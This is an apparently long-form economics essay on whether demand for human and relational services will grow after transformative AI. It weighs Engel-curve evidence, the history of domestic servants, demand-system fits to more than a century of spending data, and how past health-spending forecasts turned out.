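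The projection is a poor guide to human services after transformative AI. It assumes that productivity will grow as it did before, and it groups services by productivity growth, regardless of whether buyers want a person to provide them. Real estate and gambling count as stagnant, while performing arts and spectator sports count as progressive, with productivity growth of 1.46 per cent a year. The elasticity of substitution between telecommunications and hospitals is also little help in predicting how readily a patient would switch from a human nurse to a robot.

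But the theorem bears directly on Imas's prediction. In the example where the relational sector starts at 20 per cent of spending, its share rises to 26 per cent if the elasticity is 1.029. If the elasticity is 1.5 and the income effect is the same, the share falls to 11 per cent, even though real consumption has risen fivefold and relational services are still a luxury. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data on consumer demand elasticities that they would need to choose between such cases.

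### Who would do the spending?

Duernecker and colleagues assume that all households are identical, and the table based on Trammell's formula shows an average person's spending. If most income came from owning machines, that average could be misleading, because ownership is very unequal. Growiec and colleagues, whose framework allows for unequal ownership, cite a Gini coefficient of more than 0.9 for American shareholdings, on a scale from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one person owns everything). The coefficient for income before redistribution is 0.42.

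Inequality alone need not reduce the human services share. In Trammell's formula, human services take 12 per cent of spending at K = 2 if everyone owns the same number of machines. If instead a tenth of the population owns all the machines, while everyone still supplies one unit of human services, recalculating prices gives a share of 30 per cent. The share rises because the owners have so much machine output that they bid up the price of human services. The other nine-tenths spend all their wages on machine output.

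For the share to rise like this, the owners have to spend their income on consumption. Trammell told Patel that a person who never tires of accumulating capital will rationally save more than one who does, and in the long run will hold most of the wealth. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 5 per cent a year and the other by 2 per cent. After a century, the first person will own about 95 per cent of their combined wealth. If she spends only on machines, a growing share of the economy's spending will go to machines, even if the other person spends heavily on human services such as concerts.

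Trammell suggests several reasons why someone might always want more capital. Some people want political or religious influence. Others compete for status, perhaps by hiring a large human staff, but perhaps by trying to own the most. Once machines can build machines, two people competing over the size of their fortunes could in principle drive the labour share to zero.

Philanthropy could have the same effect. Trammell imagines a utilitarian who can turn capital into happy artificial minds and values each one at a small, constant amount. Suppose everyone had this preference and valued a mind at 0.01 units of satisfaction, a thousandth of what the first unit of ordinary machine output provides. Human services would take 79 per cent of spending at K = 10, 27 per cent at K = 100 and less than 4 per cent at K = 1,000. Ordinary machine goods still become almost worthless, but the value of capital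 never falls below 0.01. The original result therefore fails if capital has even one use that people never tire of, even if they value that use very little.

Imas doubts that many people are like this. He argued in the interview that most rich people accumulate wealth partly to be admired, and end up buying things or building libraries. Saving also depends on the return it earns. If people already have all they want of what machines make, further investment will earn less, and the rich will have more reason to spend on themselves. Patel objected that low returns do not fit with the explosive growth many people expect from AI.

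Trammell's answer was that rapid growth in machines is compatible with high spending on human services, provided that machines lose value faster than they multiply. Suppose one robot can build 100 robots in a year, but the price of a robot, measured in ballet tickets, falls by 99 per cent in that time. An owner who gives up one ticket to buy robots can then buy only one ticket a year later, so the return measured in ballet tickets is zero.

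Imas and Trammell agreed more about unusual savers. Imas said that Patel's story is right for anyone who wants wealth for its own sake, and that he had no answer if wealth became so concentrated that a few such people decided the outcome. Trammell argued that these people have always existed, but have died and left their fortunes to heirs who squandered them or to foundations that spent them. Much longer lives, or trusts that reliably keep reinvesting, would remove that check on their fortunes.

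All of this can happen without a collapse in total demand. Imas finds that automation would shrink the economy only if owners reached a hard limit on their consumption and also declined to invest the money they didn't spend, a combination he considers very unlikely. But investment has supported workers until now because people had to build the factories and the machines in them. If machines do the building, owners can invest any amount without paying wages.

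## Do the budgets of today's rich show what everyone will buy later?

Imas expects the relational sector to grow partly because its services are luxuries, and he supports this by comparing what rich and poor households buy now. If households that spend $200,000 a year spend a larger share of it on restaurants, tutors and therapists than households that spend $20,000, it seems to follow that a society where every household spends $200,000 would do the same.

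It follows only if Engel curves stay in place while incomes rise. A survey compares households that face the same prices and can buy the same things. Economic growth changes the prices and adds new things to buy, and either can shift the whole curve. Suppose two surveys, fifty years apart, gave these results in constant dollars (the figures are invented):

| Household's yearly spending | Share on human services, first survey | Share on human services, fifty years later |
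|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5% | – |
| $200,000 | 15% | 5% |
| $2,000,000 | – | 15% |

In both surveys, human services are a luxury with an income elasticity of about 1.5. But if every household's spending grew tenfold between the surveys, no household spends a larger share on them than it did before. A forecaster who had only the first survey would have expected the poorer households to triple their share.

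### What richer households buy

In the 2022 survey that Imas cites, the top fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was higher for categories such as restaurant meals and entertainment. If the top fifth spent six times as much on restaurant meals, for example, the share of its budget going to them would be 1.4 times the bottom fifth's share.

The comparison is crude. The entertainment category includes television sets as well as concert tickets, and a household's income in a single year is a poor guide to what it can afford. Even income over several years can mislead. In *The Innovation Engel Curve*, Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo (2026) used transaction records from 604,499 American households for 2015 to 2019. The poorest quarter of households by income received an average of $27,597 a year and spent $60,631, more than the next-poorest quarter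 spent. Many of them were presumably living on savings or on money that the records missed.

*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) has better evidence, because it covers the whole household budget and measures how much of each dollar ends up as someone's pay. To find the labour content of a good, Hubmer adds the wages its maker pays to the wages paid by its suppliers, their suppliers, and so on. The labour content of a car therefore includes the pay of the cleaners at the factory, whether they work for the car company or a contractor. He then works out the labour content of what each household buys.

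An earlier draft with the same title, Hubmer (2018), covers 91,894 households between 1980 and 2015. The purchases of a household at the 90th percentile of income had a labour content 6 to 8 percentage points higher than those of a household at the 10th. The draft follows labour content across 362 goods and services. For income elasticities, the published version uses the 140 that Hubmer could link to the household survey. The paper's appendix, *Supplement to "The Race Between Preferences and Technology"* (Hubmer, 2023), groups them into 22 categories, including these:

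| Category | Income elasticity | Labour content | Share of household spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 1.97 | 66% | 0.7% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.68 | 71% | 6.5% |
| Finance and insurance | 1.66 | 63% | 5.4% |
| Education | 1.43 | 79% | 2.1% |
| Health care and social assistance (paid out of pocket) | 1.35 | 75% | 3.2% |
| Retail trade | 0.74 | 72% | 11.4% |
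| Housing | 0.46 | 17% | 13.8% |
| Food, clothing and similar manufactures | 0.44 | 56% | 11.2% |

The categories where Imas would look for relational services are all luxuries with labour content above the average of about 58 per cent. This is good evidence for his view of how budgets differ today. The arts category, which Trammell used to give a sense of scale for human-intrinsic goods, has the highest income elasticity of the 22 categories but accounts for less than 1 per cent of spending.

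But labour content doesn't measure whether buyers want a person. Insurance is a luxury with high labour content, yet few people buy it for human contact. Much of Hubmer's pattern also comes from housing, which has very little labour content and takes a smaller share of rich households' budgets. Weighted by budget shares, housing accounts for more than half of the association between income elasticity and labour content across the 22 categories. Hubmer found that the association held when he dropped any one broad sector, so housing is not the whole explanation. Still, rich households' budgets are labour-intensive largely because housing takes up less of them, so we can infer little from that labour intensity about their demand for waiters and tutors.

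The association almost vanishes when spending is divided into only two categories, services and manufactured goods, because their average labour content is nearly the same. A forecast shift from manufacturing to services therefore implies little, on its own, about how much of people's spending will go to workers' pay.

Rich people may also have different tastes, which others would not adopt if they became rich. When Hubmer compared households with similar education and occupations, the association weakened by about a fifth. He also found that income elasticities were very stable from 1980 to 2015. This is reassuring about the slopes of Engel curves over one generation, but the slope in the invented surveys above did not change at all.

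### Why the labour share fell anyway

If luxuries have a high labour content, growth should raise the labour share. It fell, and Hubmer's explanation is that the income effect was real but machines took over work faster. In his model, firms spend a larger fraction of their costs on equipment when it becomes cheaper, because they can readily use it in place of workers. The price of equipment relative to consumer goods fell by about 3 per cent a year before 1982 and about 6 per cent a year afterwards. His 2018 draft divides the change in the American labour share, in percentage points, as follows:

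| | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income effect | +4.2 | +3.5 | +7.7 |
| Machines replacing labour in production | −3.6 | −8.0 | −11.6 |
| Buyers switching to goods that became cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Total in the model | +0.4 | −5.5 | −5.0 |
| Actual change | +0.2 | −6.8 | −6.6 |

The published supplement has a simpler calculation that does not depend on the model and covers consumer spending from 1982 to 2012. Shifts in spending towards labour-intensive goods raised the labour share of consumption by 3.0 percentage points, while falling labour content within goods lowered it by 8.5 points.

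Hubmer also compared households that had the same real income in different decades. The later households bought goods with less labour content, mainly because producers had come to use less labour to make the same goods. A forecast made in the 1980s from the budgets of the rich would have overestimated the share of everyone's later spending that went to workers.

The income effect is also modest for very large rises in income. At fixed prices, Hubmer's formula multiplies log growth in real spending by the association between income elasticity and labour content. With the supplement's 22 categories, a tenfold rise in real spending would add about 12 or 13 percentage points to the labour share of consumption, if the association did not change. Machines reduced that share by almost as much between 1950 and 2007.

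Imas concludes from this that demand can keep moving towards labour-intensive work while the labour share shrinks, and that the labour share can remain substantial. Trammell mainly concludes that technology can overturn the effect of getting richer, although he notes that Hubmer does not present the data as evidence about new goods. For the human services share, Imas's reading fits the numbers better, because most of the fall in the labour share happened within goods, as in the automated clinic, where patients spent the same but less of the money reached workers. The labour share's record since 1982 fits Trammell's reading better.

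### The servants who disappeared

Domestic service allows a test over a longer period. Stigler (1956), in *Routine Personal Services*, used American budgets from 1935–36 to estimate that a family with 1 per cent more income than another spent about 2 per cent more on servants. Servants were therefore about as much of a luxury as anything in Hubmer's table. The 2.6 per cent of families with incomes above $5,000 accounted for 46 per cent of spending on servants. On this evidence, Americans should have spent a growing share of their income on servants as they became richer.

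| | About 1900 | About 1940 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servants per 1,000 families | 94 | 60 | 34 |
| A servant's yearly wage | $164 | $381 | $1,036 |
| Average family income | $914 | $2,000 | $4,699 |
| Servants' wages as a share of family income | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The last row multiplies Stigler's figures together. It is approximate because it leaves out room and board and treats every servant as full-time. Even so, the share roughly halved. Stigler (1946), in *The Number of Servants, 1900-1940*, found that servants per 1,000 families also fell in Great Britain, from 192 to 145 between 1901 and 1931, and in Germany, from 145 to 72 between 1895 and 1933.

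Servants did not become much more expensive relative to family income. A full-time servant cost 18 per cent of the average family's income around 1900, 19 per cent in 1939 and 22 per cent in 1950. This helps explain why the budgets were misleading. When a survey compares families at one point in time, the rich earn far more relative to a servant's wage than the poor do. Economic growth, however, raised family incomes and servants' wages together, so the average family of 1950 could buy far more manufactured goods than its grandparents but was no closer to affording a maid. The same applies to any service sold by the hour of someone's time, as long as wages keep up with incomes. After transformative AI, they might not. If most income came from machines, average income could rise far above the wage, and the precedent would be weaker.

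Stigler thought the largest part of the explanation might be that incomes had become more equal. Across American states in 1940, he found about half a servant more per 100 families for each extra percentage point of income received by the richest 1 per cent. Average income made no detectable difference. This evidence is suggestive at best, because servants' wages and average incomes were so closely correlated across states that he couldn't rule out a separate effect of income. Delaware may also have had a large influence on the result, since its richest 1 per cent received 32 per cent of income, about twice the share in any other state.

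Stigler's other main explanation was technology. *Factors Affecting the Income of Servants* (Stigler, 1946) reports that washing machine sales rose from about 3,000 in 1909 to over 1.4 million in 1939. Commercial bakeries' share of the country's wheat flour use rose from 15 per cent in 1899 to 43 per cent in 1939. He argued that appliances made housework quicker and less unpleasant, and reduced the stigma of doing it oneself.

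Whether servants count as a human service depends on why families hired them. If a family wanted clean shirts, a washing machine was a good substitute, and the decline of servants is little evidence about demand for human company. Imas makes this argument about artisans, whose customers mostly wanted a cheap shirt or chair and so bought machine-made ones. Once such things are cheap enough, he expects spending to return to work where the person matters. But Stigler also quotes the economist Thorstein Veblen, who thought people kept servants mainly to display their wealth. If he was right, servants were close to the exclusive, status-giving services that Imas expects to grow, and they declined anyway.

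Between 1900 and 1950, the number of women working in hairdressing rose from 0.2 to 2.6 per 1,000 women, as beauty parlours took over work that women had done at home. Over the same period, the number of men in the trade, mostly barbers, fell from 3.2 to 2.6 per 1,000 men, because men had begun to shave themselves with safety razors. Barbers and beauty parlours both provided personal services face to face, and a survey of budgets in 1900 would not have shown which of them would soon lose business to a cheap gadget.

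### Luxuries that spread as they got cheaper

Many luxuries do reach everyone. In *Transforming Luxuries into Necessities*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked barcoded products in American household purchases from 2004 to 2016. New products typically started out expensive and were bought mostly by people with high incomes. Poorer households began to buy them as prices fell and competitors entered. In their model, research by existing producers and the entry of new ones contribute about equally to this spread.

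For such products, the budgets of the rich show fairly well what others will buy later. But this depends on prices falling, and Du and colleagues studied packaged goods, which producers can learn to make more cheaply. The human part of a music lesson, like Baumol's quintet, always takes the same time, so its cost falls only if the teacher's time gets cheaper. And by the time everyone buys a product, the rich may be spending their money on something newer.

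### What the top 1 per cent buy

Carvalho and colleagues classified a seller as a luxury firm if more than half of its sales went to the 1 per cent of households that spent the most. Those households spent 30 per cent of their budgets at such firms, while everyone else spent less than 1 per cent. Famous luxury brands account for little of this spending. The hundred largest luxury goods companies received about 1 per cent of spending by households at the very top and about 0.15 per cent of most households' spending.

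The top 1 per cent by income also bought less from innovative firms. Their purchases were 35 per cent less innovation-intensive than other people's when the sellers' patents were weighted by how often later patents cited them. This gives Imas some support because it suggests that the very rich turn away from the newest manufactured goods. Du and colleagues found instead that firms selling more to richer households innovate more. However, their rich households are roughly the top tenth, and their data cover only products with barcodes. Premium shampoo may well be more innovative than ordinary shampoo even if millionaires spend little of their budgets on either.

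It is unknown how much of the 30 per cent pays for human services. The transaction records identify sellers by name, and a firm with few patents and rich customers could be a private tutor or a dealer in old paintings. Carvalho and colleagues assume in their model that exclusive goods are made by labour alone, and do not derive this from the data.

The model still shows how the invented surveys at the start of this section could come about. Each household wants only a limited amount of any one mass-market good, and those rich enough to reach the limit spend the rest of their money on exclusive goods. Firms keep inventing new mass-market goods. In steady growth, the number of these goods rises as fast as household spending, so the fraction of households at the limit stays the same. The rich always spend a much larger share of their budgets on exclusive, labour-made goods than others do, but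 growth never raises the share of total spending that goes to them. Greater inequality does raise it, as Stigler's comparison of states also suggested for servants. The result depends on assuming that nobody invents new exclusive goods.

Even an accurate average for the rich would describe few rich people. Chai, Kiedaisch and Rohde (2021), in *The saturation of household spending diversity and emergent properties of representative households*, studied British budgets from 1990 to 2015. As households get richer, they at first spread their spending more evenly across categories. Beyond a certain income they concentrate it again, but different households concentrate on different things. Suppose human services take 30 per cent of spending among ten equally rich households. All ten might spend 30 per cent, or three might spend nearly everything on human services and the other seven almost nothing.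 If everyone became rich and tastes were spread in the same way, the average would be 30 per cent in both cases. If a few people ended up with most of the wealth, the average in the second case would depend heavily on whether they had the tastes of the three or the seven.

### Billionaires and medieval lords

Imas suggests looking at how billionaires spend their time and money today. They buy handmade clothes, art by particular artists and food that people have picked and cooked by hand. He gives no figures for how much of their spending goes to these things.

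In a comment under the essay, Trammell objected that the same method would have failed in the past. He argued that the rich have spent more than the poor on human-intrinsic goods since the Dark Ages, and that people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero. He thinks this is mostly because people invented other things to buy. He compares using a billionaire's spending to predict future budgets to using the spending of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England to predict how an American with $40,000 spends it now.

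Imas replied that today's rich, unlike medieval lords, can choose cheap, automated alternatives to handmade goods, yet they still lean towards relational services. He expects many new goods to be relational too. Trammell answered that this missed his point, since the rich of any period may favour handmade things only because nobody has yet invented the commodities they would prefer.

Imas's argument holds only if people who still choose human work after mass production will go on choosing it whatever machines can do later. This is convincing for handmade suits, because a billionaire who buys one could easily have bought a factory-made suit. It is much less convincing for childcare, nursing and teaching, which make up far more of his relational sector, because even a billionaire can't yet choose a machine instead.

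Trammell's argument depends instead on new machine-made goods continuing to appear, and to appeal to the rich, at least as fast as incomes grow. The medieval comparison shows that the budgets of the rich can fail to predict what everyone will buy later, but not that they must. It also relies on performers, who were only ever a small part of what Imas has in mind. Trammell granted that if medicine or a cup of coffee in a café is partly relational, the share of spending on relational goods may have risen a lot over time, and could keep rising.

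## Can the models reproduce the past?

A model used to forecast spending fifty years ahead should at least be able to account for how spending has changed over the past fifty years. Economists need records covering many decades to see how spending changes as a whole country gets richer, because a household survey only lets them compare rich and poor people in the same year.

Economists usually test these models by fitting them to the whole record. They choose the parameters that bring the model as close to the record as possible and report how close that is. This is an easier test than prediction, which would require choosing the parameters without part of the record, for example everything after 1980, and then comparing the model's spending shares for those years with the real ones. A model can fit very well and still predict badly, because with enough adjustable parameters it can match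 almost any data it was fitted to.

### What the standard models missed

Buera and Kaboski (2009), in *Can Traditional Theories of Structural Change Fit The Data?*, put the two standard explanations of structural change into one growth model. Productivity grew at different speeds in different sectors, and demand was Stone-Geary, so its income effects faded. When they compared the model with American data going back to 1870, it could not reproduce the steep fall in manufacturing and the rise in services in the later decades. To match consumption and output, it needed an implausibly low elasticity of substitution. The sectors' shares of employment also behaved differently from their shares of consumption and output, so job counts are an unreliable way to track spending.

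Buera and Kaboski suggested adding work done at home, sector-specific obstacles, and differences in workers' skills to the models. Mestieri, Kaboski and Buera later fitted a more general model with nonhomothetic CES demand to data from 39 countries in *Beyond Traditional Theories of Structural Change* (2017), and used it to study where the model and the data still differed.

### The hump in manufacturing

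For *A Theory of Structural Change That Can Fit the Data*, Alder, Boppart and Müller (2022) collected data on consumer spending and prices for the United States, Britain and Australia from 1900 to 2014, and for Canada from 1926. They left out the world wars and the worst of the Great Depression. "Food" in their data means food and drink for the home, and "services" includes rent and restaurants, so the series do not isolate human services.

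The first three columns below show the American shares. The last two simply extend straight lines, without using any model.

| | 1900 | 1950 | 2014 | 2014, if the 1900–1950 trend had continued | 1900, if the 1950–2014 trend ran backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 41% | 22% | 7% | −2% | 34% |
| Manufactured goods | 24% | 39% | 26% | 58% | 49% |
| Services | 34% | 39% | 67% | 45% | 17% |

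Between 1900 and 1950, manufactured goods' share of American spending rose by 15 percentage points and services' share rose by 5. A forecaster using those data in 1950 would have had good reason to expect manufactured goods to dominate the economy. Food's share declined steadily in all four countries, manufacturing's rose and then fell, and services' grew slowly at first and much faster later.

Most earlier studies of demand used only post-war data, in which manufacturing only falls and services only rise, so a model fitted to those years doesn't have to explain the hump in manufacturing. This probably accounts for some of the disagreement among economists. Alder and colleagues note that Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi matched post-war American data well using Stone-Geary demand, the same kind that had failed when Buera and Kaboski applied it to the longer record.

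With the pre-war years included, the Stone-Geary model has large errors in some places. In Canada, food's share of household spending fell by 16.0 percentage points between 1950 and 2014, but the fitted model gives a fall of 10.5 points because its income effects had mostly faded by then.

PIGL, Boppart's system, has lasting income effects, but like Stone-Geary it makes each good, at given prices, either a luxury at every income or a necessity at every income. Manufactured goods don't seem to fit this pattern. In surveys of American households from 2014 to 2017, their share of the budget rises with total spending among poorer households and falls among richer ones. These households all faced roughly the same prices, so changing prices can't be the whole reason for the hump.

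Alder and colleagues therefore combined the two systems, taking the fixed minimum quantities from Stone-Geary and the lasting income effects from PIGL. They call the result "intertemporally aggregable" preferences, because total saving does not depend on how unequal households are. In the version fitted to US data, manufactured goods are a luxury until the 1970s and a necessity afterwards. The combined system gives a 15.6-point fall in Canada's food share, close to the actual 16.0.

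### Good fits that disagree about the future

On a statistical measure that penalises extra parameters, the combined system beats both of its parents in all four countries. The improvement is less impressive for services, the sector that matters most here. This table shows the typical miss for the services share, in percentage points:

| | Combined system | PIGL | Stone-Geary |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
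| Britain | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Canada | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Australia | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The three systems fit more than a century of data on American services equally well. But income effects fade as households get richer in Stone-Geary and not in PIGL, so the two can give very different forecasts for a household with ten times as much to spend. The fit to American services alone gives no reason to prefer one forecast to the other.

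Extra flexibility can also make forecasts worse. Economists who work with household surveys often use the "almost ideal" demand system or its quadratic extension, which also allows a good to change from a luxury to a necessity as incomes rise. Alder and colleagues note that if incomes keep growing, both systems eventually imply negative spending on some good. Their own system avoids this, but it fits best when the minimum quantity of services that people need is set equal to the lowest quantity in the data, which suggests that this minimum reflects the sample more than people's needs.

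They did not try nonhomothetic CES. In the 39-country comparison by Comin and colleagues, it explained about twice as much variation as Stone-Geary or PIGL, with the same number of parameters. PIGL tracked services better than Stone-Geary did, but its fit suffered because it had to treat farming and manufacturing as a bundle with a single income effect. Even nonhomothetic CES left 71 per cent of the variation around each country's average unexplained.

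This, too, was a test of fit. One of the checks by Comin and colleagues, a comparison between quantities and spending, covers the same countries and years that they used to choose the parameters, although they call it an "out-of-sample test". Their evidence that the parameters are stable is more useful to a forecaster. They found similar income effects in richer and poorer countries, and a relation that holds in both is more likely to hold in the future.

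The American record before 1950 is harder for nonhomothetic CES to explain. It can produce a hump, but as long as services have the higher income parameter, growth at constant relative prices can only raise spending on services relative to manufactured goods. For every dollar they spent on manufactured goods, Americans spent $1.42 on services in 1900 and $1.00 in 1950. Alder and colleagues describe relative prices in that period as fairly stable.

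With Comin and colleagues' country estimates, the relative price of services would have had to fall by more than half to produce this change, even if real consumption had not grown. With the household estimates, the required fall is 38 per cent. This is a hard test, because manufacturing's share peaked in 1950. Still, it suggests that income parameters estimated from post-war data would have implied the wrong direction of change for the half-century before the war.

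### Did the shift to services slow down after 1990?

The post-war trend may not have lasted either. *Structural Change with Time to Consume* (Bednar and Pretnar, 2023) reports that services' share of American consumer spending rose by 11.5 percentage points from 1950 to 1970, 10.1 from 1970 to 1990 and 7 from 1990 to 2010. From 1999 to 2019 it rose by only 5.4.

Much of this slowdown is arithmetic, because as goods become a smaller part of the budget, the same proportional decline in their share frees fewer percentage points for services. If services began at 39 per cent in 1950, these gains imply that the share of goods fell from 61 per cent to 49.5, then 39.4, then 32.4. That is a decline of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 per cent a year, about as steady as in Boppart's system. But the decline seems to have slowed more recently, to roughly 0.8 per cent a year between 1999 and 2019.

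The break is clearer in the quantities people bought. Until around 1990, Americans bought more and more services relative to goods, even though the relative price of services was rising. This had been the best evidence for an income effect. After 1990, they shifted towards buying relatively more goods, and services gained share in spending only because their relative price kept rising. A price effect would produce this pattern even if the income effect were small.

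Bednar and Pretnar think the explanation is how people use their time. In their model, a household combines what it buys with its own time. It can buy groceries and cook dinner, or buy a restaurant meal and spend the evening eating it. When wages rise, an hour away from work means more lost pay, which shifts spending between goods and services if they take different amounts of time to use. Americans' time diaries suggest that the ratio of time spent using goods to time spent using services roughly doubled between the mid-1970s and 2003. From 2003 to 2019, time spent using goods rose by 11 minutes a day and time spent using services fell by about 8.

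They conclude that people now get more out of an hour with goods than they used to, perhaps because goods have improved in ways that price statistics miss. They estimate that goods were once inferior relative to services but are now luxuries relative to them, which has slowed the shift to services. Relative prices explain most of the shift since the 1950s.

The evidence on time use is thin. Only two surveys predate 2003, and neither has the weights needed to represent the population. Bednar and Pretnar also count sleep as time spent using goods, though they report that leaving out sleep and personal care does not change the direction of the trends. Like the others, their model is fitted to the data it explains. But if it is right, it undermines the role other models give to income, as well as the post-war trend. Comin and colleagues attribute most structural change to income, Boppart attributes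 about half of it in the United States to income, and Bednar and Pretnar attribute little.

Their model also gives a new reason for caution about using the budgets of today's rich to forecast spending after transformative AI. High earners spend relatively more on services, and in the model this can happen because they earn so much per hour. Someone who hires a cleaner to free up an hour for well-paid work might not do so if her income came from owning machines and she had no job.

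### Cotton, steel and cars

A sector's share can move smoothly while the industries inside it rise and fall at different times. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen 2018) covers three American industries over periods of up to two centuries. Manufacturing's share of the labour force forms a single hump, but employment peaked nearly a century later in car-making than in textiles. Each industry grew after a particular innovation: the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer process for making steel in 1856 and Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913. A demand system fitted to spending before 1913 would have contained no information about when cheap cars would arrive.

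Bessen explains the rise and fall of each industry by the many uses people have for a good. When cloth is expensive, a family buys only its most important clothes. As the price falls it buys spare clothes and then curtains, so purchases grow faster than the price falls. Once it has cloth for almost every use, a lower price makes little difference. The price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in purchases when the price falls by one per cent, therefore shrinks over time:

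| | At the start of the data | At the end of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Halving the price of cotton cloth would more than double spending on it at the 1810 elasticity, but would cut spending by almost half at the 1995 elasticity. An economist who had estimated one constant elasticity from the early decades would have got the direction of the later change wrong. The speed of automation would not have helped predict the turning point, since VoxEU's *Automation and jobs* reports that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling.

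These histories are useful because they include price changes as large as those people expect from AI. Between 1810 and 2011, output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold, while American income per person rose thirtyfold. The histories support the view that people eventually have enough of any one good, however cheap it gets. They also show that manufacturing as a whole kept growing long after textile employment peaked, because people had other things to buy.

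Bessen writes of predictions, but he fits his demand curves to the whole of each series, so their very close match (an R² of at least 0.982) is little evidence that anyone could have made the forecast. For cotton and steel, the estimation data end in 1995 and 1982 respectively, and his employment estimates continue beyond those dates. In both industries, actual employment then fell below the estimates. Bessen plausibly attributes this to globalisation, but a forecaster who had not foreseen globalisation would have been just as wrong. Bessen limits his framework to the next 10 or 20 years, partly because markets that are growing now may become saturated.

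Spending on different services also responds differently to income. Comin and colleagues divided the economy into nine sectors and found the strongest income effect in finance, insurance and real estate, which includes few human services. Among American households, they found that housing is at least as much of a luxury as other services, whereas Hubmer estimated that it is clearly a necessity. Housing is the largest category in the household survey, so this disagreement can change the forecast for every other service.

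### The test that is missing

Alder and colleagues, Comin and colleagues, and Bednar and Pretnar did not hold back a block of years and try to predict it, though their data would allow this. An economist could fit each demand system to the four countries' spending up to 1950, supply the actual prices and total spending for later years, and compare the predicted shares with the real ones. This would test the demand system alone. She could then repeat the test using forecasts of prices and total spending, since nobody forecasting the effects of AI will know those in advance.

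The results would mean little unless compared with simple rules. For the services share in America in 2014, a forecast of no change since 1950 misses by 28 percentage points, and a straight line through 1900 and 1950 misses by 22. A demand system adds nothing to these rules unless it beats both. The economist could also test other cut-off dates. Using only data up to 1990, for instance, would show which models could have predicted the turn back towards goods. Each model should also give a range, so that the economist can check whether the real shares fall inside it as often as they should.

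She could also fit a model to three countries and predict the fourth, though the existing estimates suggest this would be difficult. In PIGL, part of each budget share shrinks as households get richer. Doubling a household's spending cuts that part by 21 per cent with the Canadian estimates and by 46 per cent with the Australian ones.

A version of this test for human services would need narrower categories. Alder and colleagues built their three sectors from more detailed spending data, so it may be possible to follow restaurants, private teaching and personal care separately, at least for some countries. The record covers enough growth to make the test informative, since American spending per person, measured against the price of manufactured goods, rose more than 18-fold between 1900 and 2014. But machines never came close to doing all the work in those years, so passing the test wouldn't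 show that a model can forecast spending if they do.

Hiding the later data would not fully solve the problem, because the people who designed these models had already seen it. Boppart chose his equations to produce a steady decline in the goods share, and Alder and colleagues wanted a system that could reproduce the hump. An economist in 1950 would not have known that a model needed either feature. The fairest evidence comes from forecasts that people published before they could know the outcome.

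## How have published forecasts of service spending turned out?

Health care has a long record of numerical forecasts because the US government has to plan for the cost of public insurance programmes such as Medicare and Medicaid. Health care also includes much of the nursing and care work in Imas's relational sector. The *NHE Fact Sheet* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, puts American health spending in 2024 at $5.3 trillion, or 18.0 per cent of GDP. Hospitals received about 31 per cent of that, doctors and clinics 21 per cent, and makers and sellers of prescription drugs 9 per cent. Health forecasts therefore show how well economists can predict the share of a large service sector, but only part of that sector consists of human services.

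### Small gaps over long periods

In November 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published 75-year projections of health spending in *The Long-Term Outlook for Health Care Spending* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2007). Between 1975 and 2005, health spending per person had grown about 2.1 percentage points a year faster than GDP per person, after adjusting for ageing. The CBO assumed that this gap would continue at first and then narrow from 2018, just enough to keep people's other consumption from falling. With the effect of an ageing population added, health spending would reach 25 per cent of GDP in 2025 and 49 per cent in 2082.

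The 2025 figure can now be compared with an official estimate of 18.4 per cent, reported in *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise* by CRFB, a budget research group in Washington. The 2017 projection in the table is the sum of spending by the payers listed in *Health spending and the GDP* (2007), a news report on the CBO study.

| | CBO's 2007 projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17.4% | 17.3% |
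| 2017 | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| 2025 | 25% | 18.4% (estimate) |

CBO's projection of health spending was almost exactly right after five years, about 2 percentage points too high after ten, and nearly 7 points too high after eighteen. The real errors are slightly larger, because CBO left out medical research and construction, which the official total includes as investment, according to the American Medical Association.

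The error grew because a growth gap compounds. If spending on a service grows 1 per cent a year faster than the economy, its share is multiplied by 1.01 every year. A service that starts with 15 per cent of GDP would follow these paths:

| Growth gap | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 15.8% | 19% | 25% |
| 1% a year | 16.6% | 25% | 41% |
| 2% a year | 18.3% | 40% | 109% |

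The three forecasts differ so little after ten years that one recession could hide the difference, but the highest is impossible after a century. CBO calculated that if the 1975 to 2005 gaps between growth in health spending and growth in GDP continued, health spending would reach 99 per cent of GDP by 2082.

The effect of an income elasticity compounds in a similar way. At fixed prices, a constant elasticity multiplies a good's share of spending by the factor by which income has grown, raised to the power (elasticity − 1). Income that grows by 2 per cent a year rises about 7.2-fold in a century. A share of 15 per cent would then rise to 25 per cent with an elasticity of 1.25, and to 40 per cent with an elasticity of 1.5. Economists often disagree about elasticities by more than the 0.25 between these two values.

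CBO's projection implied that the health share would grow by about 2.7 per cent a year until 2025, including the effect of ageing, but it grew by less than 1 per cent a year. In a later review of its own accuracy, CBO reported that Medicare spending per beneficiary grew by 6.6 per cent a year between 1987 and 2005, but by 2.2 per cent a year between 2013 and 2019. Even in 2010, CBO had not fully anticipated the slowdown, and its projections of federal health spending for the next decade were 9 per cent too high. CBO concluded that existing research did not fully explain the change.

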